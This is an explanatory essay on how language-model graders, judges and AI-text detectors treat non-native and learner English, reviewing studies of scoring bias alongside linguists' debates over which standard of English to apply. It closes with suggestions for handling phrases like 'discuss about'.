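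They took off marks anyway. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average, compared with the original versions.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, most of the losses were close to zero. The only significant one came from Qwen, which took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. With 12 comparisons outside the essays, chance alone would produce a result that strong nearly one time in five. The models apparently treated "2x is becoming 8" as correct algebra, but they gave nearly full marks to most maths answers, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

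It is harder to say how many marks an essay should lose for its wording, because precision is part of an argument's quality, and slang or an odd preposition can blur a point. Jadhav and colleagues gave each question a single human score and did not have people grade the reworded essays, so a careful human marker might have taken marks off those essays too. The study used only 20 essay questions, the researchers made up the non-native phrasing themselves, and both models date from 2024.

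The order of the score losses doesn't fit well with the idea that models learned to mark essays from tutors' corrections. Tutors spend much of their time on grammatical errors, which lowered scores the least here, while learners seldom need help with informal language. Jadhav and colleagues suggest instead that models associate informal language with the low-quality web pages where it often appears. But the order may partly reflect how much of each essay changed, since a slangy rewrite may change almost every sentence, while adding grammatical errors may change only a few words.

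A loss of 1.35 points is enough to put a good essay below one that deserves a point less. This suggests that models might prefer a weak argument in polished English to a sound one with learner errors, but Jadhav and colleagues did not test this directly, since they used only good answers, with human scores from 7 to 10. A proper test would need four versions of each essay, with a sound and a flawed argument each written in both polished and learner English.

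A larger experiment with newer models found almost no preference for native style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in several ways without changing its content. The native version used a wider range of words and sentence patterns than the non-native version. For example, one native version began "Systematically investigating such effects is no straightforward matter", while the non-native version had "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult". In another pair of rewrites, one version stated its claims firmly and the other hedged them with words like "appears" and "seeking to".

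Six models then reviewed every version and gave it an overall score out of 10. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher score. The scores were tied for the remaining papers.

| Reviewing model | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hedged higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
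| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

None of the differences between native and non-native versions was significant, while all six models significantly preferred the confident versions. To check whether the native and non-native rewrites were too similar for a model to tell apart, Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Even without that instruction, the models evidently detected the difference in style, because their written comments praised the presentation of the native versions slightly more often, but this hardly affected their scores.

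These results don't contradict the essay experiment, because the non-native papers contained no deliberate grammatical errors and shared most of their sentences with the originals. These reviewers penalize a narrower vocabulary only slightly. The results don't show how much they would penalize an error like "play the sports", or whether newer models would be as fair to a student's essay, which offers less evidence to judge than a research paper.

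The models prefer confident wording mainly because they penalize heavy hedging. All six scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals. Some of the penalty may be fair, since an author who writes that a method "appears" to work is claiming less than one who writes that it works. The size of the effect is harder to defend for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the hedged one.

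This could still disadvantage learners. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite research showing that native and non-native writers differ in how precisely they express certainty. A learner who often writes "maybe" could lose marks even if the model does not penalize non-native English as such.

### Human readers reward polish too

Human reviewers are hardly a neutral standard. In an experiment summarised by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, reviewers rated abstracts lower when the same scientific content was written in non-native-like rather than native-like English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this evidence preliminary. At the medical journal *Stroke*, submissions from countries where English is not the main language got lower priority scores and fewer acceptances, even after statistical adjustment for other differences. That adjustment can't remove every difference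 in research quality, so the experiment with matched abstracts is the better evidence.

Exam scores and published reviews could therefore teach a model to favour polished wording, just as raters' preferences in post-training could. Close agreement with human graders doesn't show that a model is fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the conference's human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other, but it also had the most lopsided preference for confident wording of the models tested.

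### Scores for real learners' essays

Researchers can control errors they invent, but they need real essays to learn whether the problem affects students. The simplest test is whether scores fall as errors increase. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports only a weak negative correlation between Llama 3's scores and the number of mistakes in students' essays. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because students who make more mistakes may also have weaker arguments.

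Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared writers whom human raters had placed at the same level. The study used the 12,100 TOEFL essays that Gururangan and colleagues had run through their quality filter, with equal numbers from speakers of 11 first languages. Human raters scored the essays on a five-point scale for ETS, which runs the exam, but the public collection gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay. Gayed used a version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 other TOEFL essays to predict scores.

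In every band, Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, Gemma moved 51% of those by European-language writers up to medium, but only 34% of those by East Asian writers.

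The number of training essays from each language group is an unlikely cause of these score differences. Gayed found that groups with more of the 480 essays did not get higher scores. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and also scored below average. However, Gemma also learned from the human scores on those essays, so if the raters were more generous to European writers, it could have learned the same preference.

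Another possibility is that the European writers' essays really were better. The medium band includes human scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, so two medium essays can differ by a whole point. Human raters placed 43% of the European-language essays in the high band but only 22% of the East Asian ones. A group with more essays in the high band is also likely to have medium essays that score closer to 3.5.

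The published share of each group's essays in each band allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If each group's scores follow a bell curve that fits those shares, the average human score within the medium band would be about 3.11 for European-language writers and 3.02 for East Asian writers. That difference would explain less than 0.1 points of the 0.33-point gap.

Inconsistent human ratings could explain more of it, since any rater is sometimes too harsh or too generous. The European-language writers did better overall, so those in the medium band are more likely to be good writers who got a harsh rating, and a second, fair rater would tend to score them higher. Gayed notes that the original half-point scores or new human ratings would settle the question.

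An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed cites, found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The model scored all four language groups tested higher than human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, whom Gemma also favoured most. Because the pattern appeared in two different models, it is less likely to be a quirk of one. But both studies used essays from the same collection, so the models may have been responding to the same real strengths in the writing.

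The TOEFL tests English, so its scores are supposed to depend partly on wording. Even a proven bias in favour of European writers would therefore not show that Gemma rewarded fluency over a sound argument.

### Recognising the writer as non-native

A model might also mark an essay differently because it has guessed the writer's background. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read 5,592 essays by American school students on six topics. In one session it guessed whether each writer was a native speaker, and in another it scored the essay from 1 to 6. The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of trained human raters.

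When GPT-4o had correctly guessed whether a student was a native English writer, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or declined to guess, its error was slightly smaller for non-native writers. The model seems to score students differently when it correctly identifies whether they are native writers.

There are several reasons for doubt. GPT-4o correctly guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for 75% to 87% of the essays, depending on the topic, but 90% of all the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been right more often overall. Non-native speakers wrote only 561 of the essays, and two thirds of those were about distance learning. When Yang and colleagues analysed the six topics separately, they found a significant effect in the expected direction for three and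 in the opposite direction for one.

Their published results also don't show whether the recognised non-native writers got scores that were too high or too low. A larger error could mean GPT-4o was too lenient with them.

The essays the model recognised as non-native are presumably the ones with the most obvious signs of another language, so they may be harder to score regardless of how the model classifies the writer. A better experiment would have the model score the same essay several times, with a different language background given for the writer each time. Reusens and colleagues did something similar with ordinary questions, and the labels had little effect on GPT-4o's answers.

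### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Models also grade other models' answers. Developers use these grades to compare systems, and sometimes use them instead of human preferences in post-training. A grading model that rewards fluent wording could pass this preference on to assistants trained on its grades.

Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that language models used as judges could prefer answers made longer by repetition, although GPT-4 did so much less often than the other judges. Length isn't the same as fluency, but this was an early sign that these judges could reward superficial features of an answer.

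A more relevant possibility is that judges favour text with low surprisal. This is hard to test because a predictable answer may simply be a better one. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues therefore compared models' ratings with people's. The models rated text with low perplexity, meaning low average surprisal, higher than people did, whether or not the model had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models seem to favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists further work that connects likelihood with biased judgments.

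Predictability is only part of what judges respond to, though. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in a different language. When the question was in English, most models leaned towards the English answer. For M-Prometheus, a model built to judge text in many languages, the correlation between an answer's surprisal (how unpredictable it was) and how much the model favoured it was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so surprisal accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. A preference related to language remained when the difference in surprisal was the same.

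A second multilingual study appears to show the opposite. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English, French or Italian. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. The languages whose text the models predicted least well tended to get the highest scores.

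In the first design, a judge compared two answers directly, while in the second it scored one answer at a time, with the question in the same language as the answer. Judges may score more strictly in some languages than in others and still rank the answers within each language in much the same order. For a learner writing in English, the comparison within one language matters most, and there the relationship often reversed. For ordinary chat questions, answers that were less predictable to a model mostly got lower scores than other answers in the same language.

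Answer length complicates even this evidence about fluency, because the researchers added up surprisal over the whole answer. Longer answers have more tokens and therefore a higher total, so the pattern could partly reflect a preference for short answers.

None of these experiments used learner English. Mire and colleagues' results on African American English show that reward models can prefer standard wording in an answer, but their tests don't separate the effect of predictability from bias against the dialect. A comparable test for learner English would have a judge compare "play sports" with both "play the sports" and an unusual but correct phrase that has the same surprisal as "play the sports". If the judge marked down only the learner's phrase, predictability could not be the reason.

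### Detectors that took learners for machines

Programs that try to identify machine-written text are the best-known example of software that disadvantages non-native writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and hardly any of the American ones. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 were flagged by all seven.

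Those 18 essays had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. Language models tend to write predictable text, so detectors may treat predictability as a sign of machine writing. Learners with a small vocabulary also write predictably, even when they make mistakes. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a follow-up in which ChatGPT replaced the learners' words with ones a native speaker might choose. The detectors then flagged far fewer of the essays as machine-written. When ChatGPT simplified the American students' vocabulary, the detectors flagged more of their essays.

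A detector of this kind penalises predictable wording rather than incorrect English, so it may flag a flawless but simple essay and pass one with an unusual mistake. An essay grader that favours low-surprisal text makes nearly the reverse error, because it rewards predictable wording.

Learner writing can be more or less predictable to a language model than native writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured average surprisal per token, which is higher for less predictable text, in essays by native and non-native writers of Czech. The non-native essays scored 3.48 and the native ones 3.19, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues had found in English. When Al Ali and colleagues applied the same method to the English essays, the TOEFL writers scored 2.50 and the American students 2.99.

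Their explanation is that a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal and grammatical errors raise it. In Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong, the errors have the larger effect. The English comparison may also exaggerate the role of vocabulary, because it compares people preparing for an exam with thirteen-year-olds, who also make plenty of mistakes. A general preference for low surprisal therefore wouldn't always hurt learners, and could favour a learner's simple essay over a native speaker's more inventive one.

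Later tests of detectors have had mixed results:

- Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector for Czech.
- Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).
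- Pangram, another detection company, wrongly flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) attributes the first result to the mix of texts it used for training.
- Stowe and colleagues, whose work *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes, tested sixteen systems and found that they still labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often.

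The companies have an interest in good results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports very few false alarms from Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on admissions essays written before ChatGPT. Counting verdicts of "mixed" authorship as false alarms raised the rates considerably.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native authors, each in its original form and as corrected by a native-speaking editor, so they did not have to compare different groups of writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the 13 AI-text detectors had false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags everything is useless for any writer, so the highest rates reflect how those detectors were set up more than they reflect non-native English.

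Professional editing had opposite effects on different AI-text detectors. MAGE flagged 17% of the manuscripts before editing and 8% after, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% before and 32% after. If the detectors shared a standard of good English, editing should have changed their results in the same direction. Detector bias is therefore weak evidence that models treat non-native wording as a sign of poor quality, because the bias depends on each detector's method and training data.

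### What corrections of form might teach about quality

The editors in that study could correct grammar, punctuation, word choice and clarity, but they had to preserve the author's meaning. Similarly, a language tutor who changes "play the sports" to "play sports" usually leaves a student's claim about the benefits of exercise alone, even if the argument for it is weak. Correction text therefore contains many pairs in which the second version makes the same point in better English.

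This suggests a way in which correction text could teach a model to judge form first. Suppose that a model's idea of a text's quality, *r*, depends on its content *C* and its form *F*, with weights α and β:

$$r = \alpha C + \beta F$$

If a learner's text and its correction have the same content, the difference between them is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} - r_{\text{learner}} = \beta\,(F_{\text{corrected}} - F_{\text{learner}})$$

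When a tutor corrects only the wording of a text, the original and corrected versions have the same content. A model could learn from such pairs that better form means higher quality, but not how much content matters. If it learned about quality mainly from tutors' corrections, it might give a lot of weight to grammatical details, such as the use of "a" and "the", and very little to whether an argument is sound.

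Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis. Nguyen's essay-scoring experiments come closest, but they involved further training on learners' essays and did not compare corrected with uncorrected versions. The effect may also be small, because pretraining doesn't involve scoring text and most corrections come without a mark for the whole text. Models can also learn that content matters from the many online reviews, debates and arguments in which people attack each other's reasoning. A model could even learn the opposite lesson from a tutor's corrections, that an essay's ideas can be left as they are while its grammar is changed.

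A simpler explanation is that wording is a useful clue to content, because people who take care over their wording have often taken care over their argument too. A model could therefore rely on the wording when an argument is hard to assess. This would explain two results from the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues that the hypothesis about corrections does not predict. The models penalised non-native phrasing in essays but barely at all in maths and programming, where they could check the answer, and they deducted the most marks for informal language, which tutors rarely correct.

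Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training copies of one model on different feedback. One copy would get essays in which a teacher had corrected only the English, and another would get the same essays with the argument improved and the learner's errors left in place. If corrections of form teach a model to judge by form, the first copy should take more marks off a well-argued essay for the phrase "play the sports" than the second.

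## Which standard of English should a model apply

Suppose someone asks a model to check a message that begins "We need to discuss about the problem." Deleting "about" probably helps a writer who is preparing for an English exam, but if the writer is a Nigerian civil servant addressing colleagues, the same edit may replace an ordinary local phrase with a foreign one. Counting such edits can't settle whether a model should make them, because that depends on what the writer hopes to get from a correction and on whose usage the writer ought to follow, a question linguists have disputed for decades.

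### The case for one standard

Randolph Quirk, a British grammarian, argued for a single standard in a 1988 lecture to language teachers in Japan. In the published version, *Language varieties and standard language* (1989), he calls it "dangerously mistaken" to treat learners' errors as evidence that new varieties of English are emerging, particularly where teachers then abandon Standard English as the model. He also distinguishes ethnopolitical labels for varieties from linguistic ones. A label like "Nigerian English" may identify a group of writers without showing that they share norms a teacher could teach.

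The rest of the argument is about fairness. Learners study English largely to gain access to international communication, and in Quirk's view a teacher who accepts "discuss about" denies them some of that access. Employers will still judge applicants by standard English, whatever the applicants were taught, and those with the fewest other advantages have the most to lose.

This position doesn't require a model to enforce every rule people complain about. In the newspaper article *More than just talking proper*, Quirk objects that people equate grammar with a few disputed points, such as the split infinitive. For Quirk, Standard English is a matter of words and meanings, not accent.

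In a review of English around the world, McArthur (2001) raises the harder question of whose Standard English to use. In 1900 the answer would have been the King's or Queen's English, the usage of a small and socially confident British minority. Today a model has to choose at least between British and American forms. That choice affects how it should treat "travelling", but not "discuss about", which editors in both countries would change.

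Most learners side with Quirk when researchers ask them. Ilona Leki surveyed 100 students in American university writing courses for *The Preferences of ESL Students for Error Correction in College-Level Writing Classes* (1991), and most wanted their teachers to mark every error. Ivor Timmis asked about 400 students in 14 countries for *Native-Speaker Norms and International English* (2002) whether they would rather sound like a native speaker or speak clearly with their own country's accent. About two thirds chose to sound native, though students in India, Pakistan and South Africa tended to prefer their local accent.

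Both surveys are much older than chatbots, and wanting a native accent doesn't imply wanting one's emails rewritten. Learners may also want native English only because exams and employers reward it. That doesn't weaken Quirk's argument, which depends on those rewards being real.

### Other standards

*English Today*, a magazine about the language, reprinted Quirk's lecture in 1990. The magazine's later editorial, *Its name is Legion*, introduces a reply by Braj Kachru, an Indian-born linguist who worked in the United States. In *Liberation Linguistics and the Quirk Concern* (1991), Kachru called Quirk's approach "deficit linguistics" because it treats differences from native usage as shortcomings.

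Kachru objected mainly that Quirk had treated two different situations as one. In Japan and China, part of what Kachru called the Expanding Circle, people mostly learn English as a foreign language. In India, Nigeria and Singapore, part of the Outer Circle, people have used English for generations in courts, schools and newspapers, mainly with one another. Their usage has had time to settle into norms, and they have little reason to check it against British or American usage, which belongs to the Inner Circle.

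In *Models for Non-Native Englishes* (1982), Kachru distinguished acceptable deviations from mistakes. A deviation is systematic within a variety and develops from the setting where people use it, while a mistake comes from incomplete learning. (Corder used "mistake" to mean a slip.) By this test, "discuss about" may be a deviation in a Nigerian newspaper and a mistake in a Japanese beginner's homework, so a model can't classify it from the sentence alone.

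Jennifer Jenkins and Barbara Seidlhofer started from the fact that much of the world's English is used among non-native speakers, which researchers call English as a lingua franca. For *The Phonology of English as an International Language* (2000), Jenkins studied conversations between learners with different first languages and noted which pronunciations caused misunderstandings. She found that the difference between long and short vowels, as in "leave" and "live", mattered for being understood, while the "th" sounds mostly did not, although teachers spend a lot of time on them.

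Seidlhofer made a similar proposal about grammar in *Research Perspectives on Teaching English as a Lingua Franca* (2004). Early results suggested that several typical errors rarely obstruct communication, including a missing third-person *-s*, missing or surplus articles, and redundant prepositions, as in "We have to study about". "Play the sports" and "discuss about" contain errors of these kinds. Idioms that only one speaker knew were more likely to cause trouble. If so, a fluency edit that replaces a learner's plain phrase with a native idiom could make a text harder for its actual readers to understand.

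Much of this evidence comes from conversation, where a listener can ask what someone meant, but the reader of a contract or an exam script usually can't ask. As Quirk argued, being understood may also not be enough to get a job.

The table applies the three positions to "discuss about" and to the learner plural "informations".

| Position | "discuss about the problem" | "informations" | What decides the matter |
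|---|---|---|---|
| Single standard (Quirk) | Error | Error | Standard English |
| World Englishes (Kachru) | Acceptable if educated users of the writer's variety accept it | An error for a learner in China; elsewhere it depends on local usage | The norms of the writer's own community |
| Lingua franca (Jenkins, Seidlhofer) | Acceptable, since the meaning is clear | Acceptable, since the meaning is clear | Whether the intended readers understand |

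### What an error tag leaves out

The choice of standard also affects research on learners. Bley-Vroman (1983) argues in *The Comparative Fallacy in Interlanguage Studies* that researchers can misunderstand a learner's language if they describe it only by its distance from the target language. The terms "error" and "obligatory context" (a place where the target language requires a certain form) have no meaning without a target. According to Kim's *The Comparative Fallacy in SLA Literature*, Bley-Vroman warned that such comparisons can undermine a study's validity by distorting how researchers interpret their data.

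In an invented example, a learner who believes that "the" always follows "play" writes ten sentences, four about playing "the piano" or "the guitar" and six about playing "the sports" or "the chess". A corrector marks the six unnecessary articles. The learner's 40% accuracy looks like guesswork, but all ten sentences follow the same rule.

An error-tagged corpus builds in this comparison, because its error codes and corrected versions both depend on a target language. The learner's rule has no tag, and neither do the four sentences about instruments. The evidence for the rule is still in the corpus, though, and Gilquin points out that researchers can study the correct uses alongside the incorrect ones. Correction text on the web often omits the correct uses. A lesson on common errors may print "play the sports" without the sentences about pianos that would explain the error.

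Gilquin also notes that advanced learners may sound foreign as much from how often they use certain words as from errors. For example, learners from several first-language backgrounds use "make somebody feel" more often than native writers do. Researchers call this "overuse" and mean the term neutrally, but the baseline is still native English. A fluency edit may remove such a phrase even though no single use of it is wrong.

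In 2015, Sylviane Granger proposed a revised method that lets researchers choose another baseline, such as Singapore English or the English of competent non-native users. Annotators could apply the same idea to corrections by recording one version for an international exam and another for a reader in Singapore. Developers could then train or test a model on both.

Bley-Vroman's argument is about describing learners' language, and it is not a reason for proofreaders to stop comparing learners' writing with standard English. Someone who submits a cover letter for checking has asked for that comparison. The argument applies more strongly when a model tries to explain to learners why they keep making an error.

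### Whether correction helps people learn

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, correcting learners' grammar might be pointless. John Truscott argued in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (1996) that studies had found no real benefit, and that this was to be expected because learners acquire grammar gradually and partly in a fixed order. A correction will therefore often come at the wrong time, or teach a rule that the learner can recite but not use. Correction also takes up time and may lead students to write simpler sentences to avoid being corrected. Truscott knew that students wanted correction but didn't consider this a good reason to provide it.

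Dana Ferris replied in *The Case for Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (1999) that Truscott had grouped very different kinds of correction together and drawn too firm a conclusion from a few studies that were hard to compare. Ferris agreed with Truscott that the evidence was thin, but thought selective and clear correction could help, especially with "treatable" errors, which break a rule that the learner can look up. Unidiomatic word choices are less treatable, and "discuss about" is closer to these because learners have to memorise which verbs take a preposition.

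Later experiments have mostly supported Ferris, but they also give reason to doubt that an improved draft proves the writer has learned anything. In *Error Correction, Revision, and Learning* (2008), Truscott and Hsu had 47 students in Taiwan revise a story. Students whose errors the teacher had underlined made better revisions, but a week later they wrote a new story no more accurately than the others.

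Two other experiments did find lasting improvement in new writing. In *Evidence in Support of Written Corrective Feedback* (2008), John Bitchener corrected only two uses of articles, "a" for a first mention and "the" for later mentions. Among the 75 learners in New Zealand, those who received corrections still did better than the uncorrected group two months later. Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012) corrected every kind of error in texts by 268 secondary school students in the Netherlands. The students wrote more accurately four weeks later, and their sentences had not become simpler.

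Correction can therefore teach, at least over a few months and when learners act on it. A chatbot that returns a clean copy lets the learner skip that step. In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared 44 Hong Kong students who had written with older models and 46 who had used newer ones. They report that the newer models raised weaker students' marks, possibly hiding how much English those students knew, but that compositions with more help from a model tended to get lower marks from human raters. One group wrote stories and the other feature articles, so the comparison is rough.

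### A non-native yardstick in a scoring prompt

Developers can set a model's standard of English in its instructions instead of leaving it to training. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had three models score 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The standard for accuracy in their instructions, which they adapted from a rubric for human raters, is "a proficient non-native ELF speaker, not an English native speaker", where ELF means English as a lingua franca. The highest overall score is for an ideal professional ELF user, however far from native that person sounds.

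Under the rubric, raters should also ignore minor errors that occur only once, since these may be slips. This rule puts Corder's distinction between mistakes and errors into a prompt. Raters should therefore not penalize a single "discuss about". If a writer repeats it, they have to decide whether a proficient non-native speaker would write it, and many such speakers do.

Bannò and colleagues compared the models' scores with calibrated scores from 12 human raters. GPT-4.1's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the calibrated scores, compared with 0.78 for a single rater picked at random for each essay. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 used the non-native standard, because applying a native standard and taking two points off every essay would have produced the same ranking. One could test this by scoring the essays again with "native speaker" in the instructions and checking whether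 the scores fall, especially for essays with phrases like "discuss about".

Human raters may not apply such a standard consistently either. Eighty people originally scored the essays, and their agreement on accuracy was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the 12 raters who scored consistently on every part of the rubric, but their agreement was still only 0.51. The raters may have disagreed about which standard to apply, or some may have been stricter than others.

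A non-native standard can still favor certain styles. The same rubric treats "I speculate" as more complex than "I think", and counts phrases such as "I strongly believe" as signs of a writer's willingness to communicate.

### What to do with "discuss about"

The right standard depends partly on what the user asks for. When someone asks for proofreading and names a reader or variety of English, the model should follow it. For example, it should change "discuss about" to "discuss" in an application to an American university, but leave it in a memo for Nigerian colleagues who use the phrase themselves. If the request gives no clue, the model should probably delete "about" and briefly note that some varieties of English accept it. An exam candidate whose error goes uncorrected may lose marks without learning why, while a Nigerian writer who sees the note can put the word back. This still makes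 native usage the default, and Jenkins or Seidlhofer might object to that, but people who ask for proofreading usually expect a reader who will notice departures from it. The same default would apply to "informations". "Travelling" needs no change unless the writer has asked for American spelling.

A learner who asks to be taught needs an explanation rather than a clean copy. The model could point out that "discuss" takes its object directly, like "mention", whereas "talk" needs "about", and then let the learner repair the sentence. For "informations", it could explain that adding *-s* is the right rule for most nouns but that English treats "information" as uncountable. This acknowledges the learner's own system, as Bley-Vroman would want, and then gives the standard form. If the learner lives in Lagos, the model should add that people there may well say "discuss about" but that an international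 examiner will probably mark it wrong. Given the experiments on correction, it makes sense to start with one or two recurring errors and leave the rest for later, unless the learner wants everything marked.

When a teacher asks a model to mark content alone, neither phrase should affect the mark. None of the three positions justifies calling an argument weaker because its author wrote "informations". By any of these standards, models that had been told to ignore style were therefore wrong to take points off essays for non-native phrasing, unless the phrasing made the argument harder to follow.

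Asking for separate marks may not be enough to prevent this. Susanto and colleagues used Hong Kong's official exam scheme, which has separate marks for content, language and organisation. But in the experiment by Bannò and colleagues, GPT-4.1's overall scores matched the human scores for logic more closely (0.92) than its own logic scores did (0.81). The human scores for logic also had a correlation of 0.98 with the human overall scores. Good arguments and good English may have gone together in these essays, or the raters' general impression may have influenced every mark.

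Finally, someone who asks "Can we discuss about my visa?" wants help with a visa, so the model should answer the question without correcting it. The model doesn't need to copy "discuss about" either, since models tend to exaggerate regional varieties when they imitate them. It can follow the user's spelling if they write "colour", and choose plain words over idioms if the user seems to be a learner.
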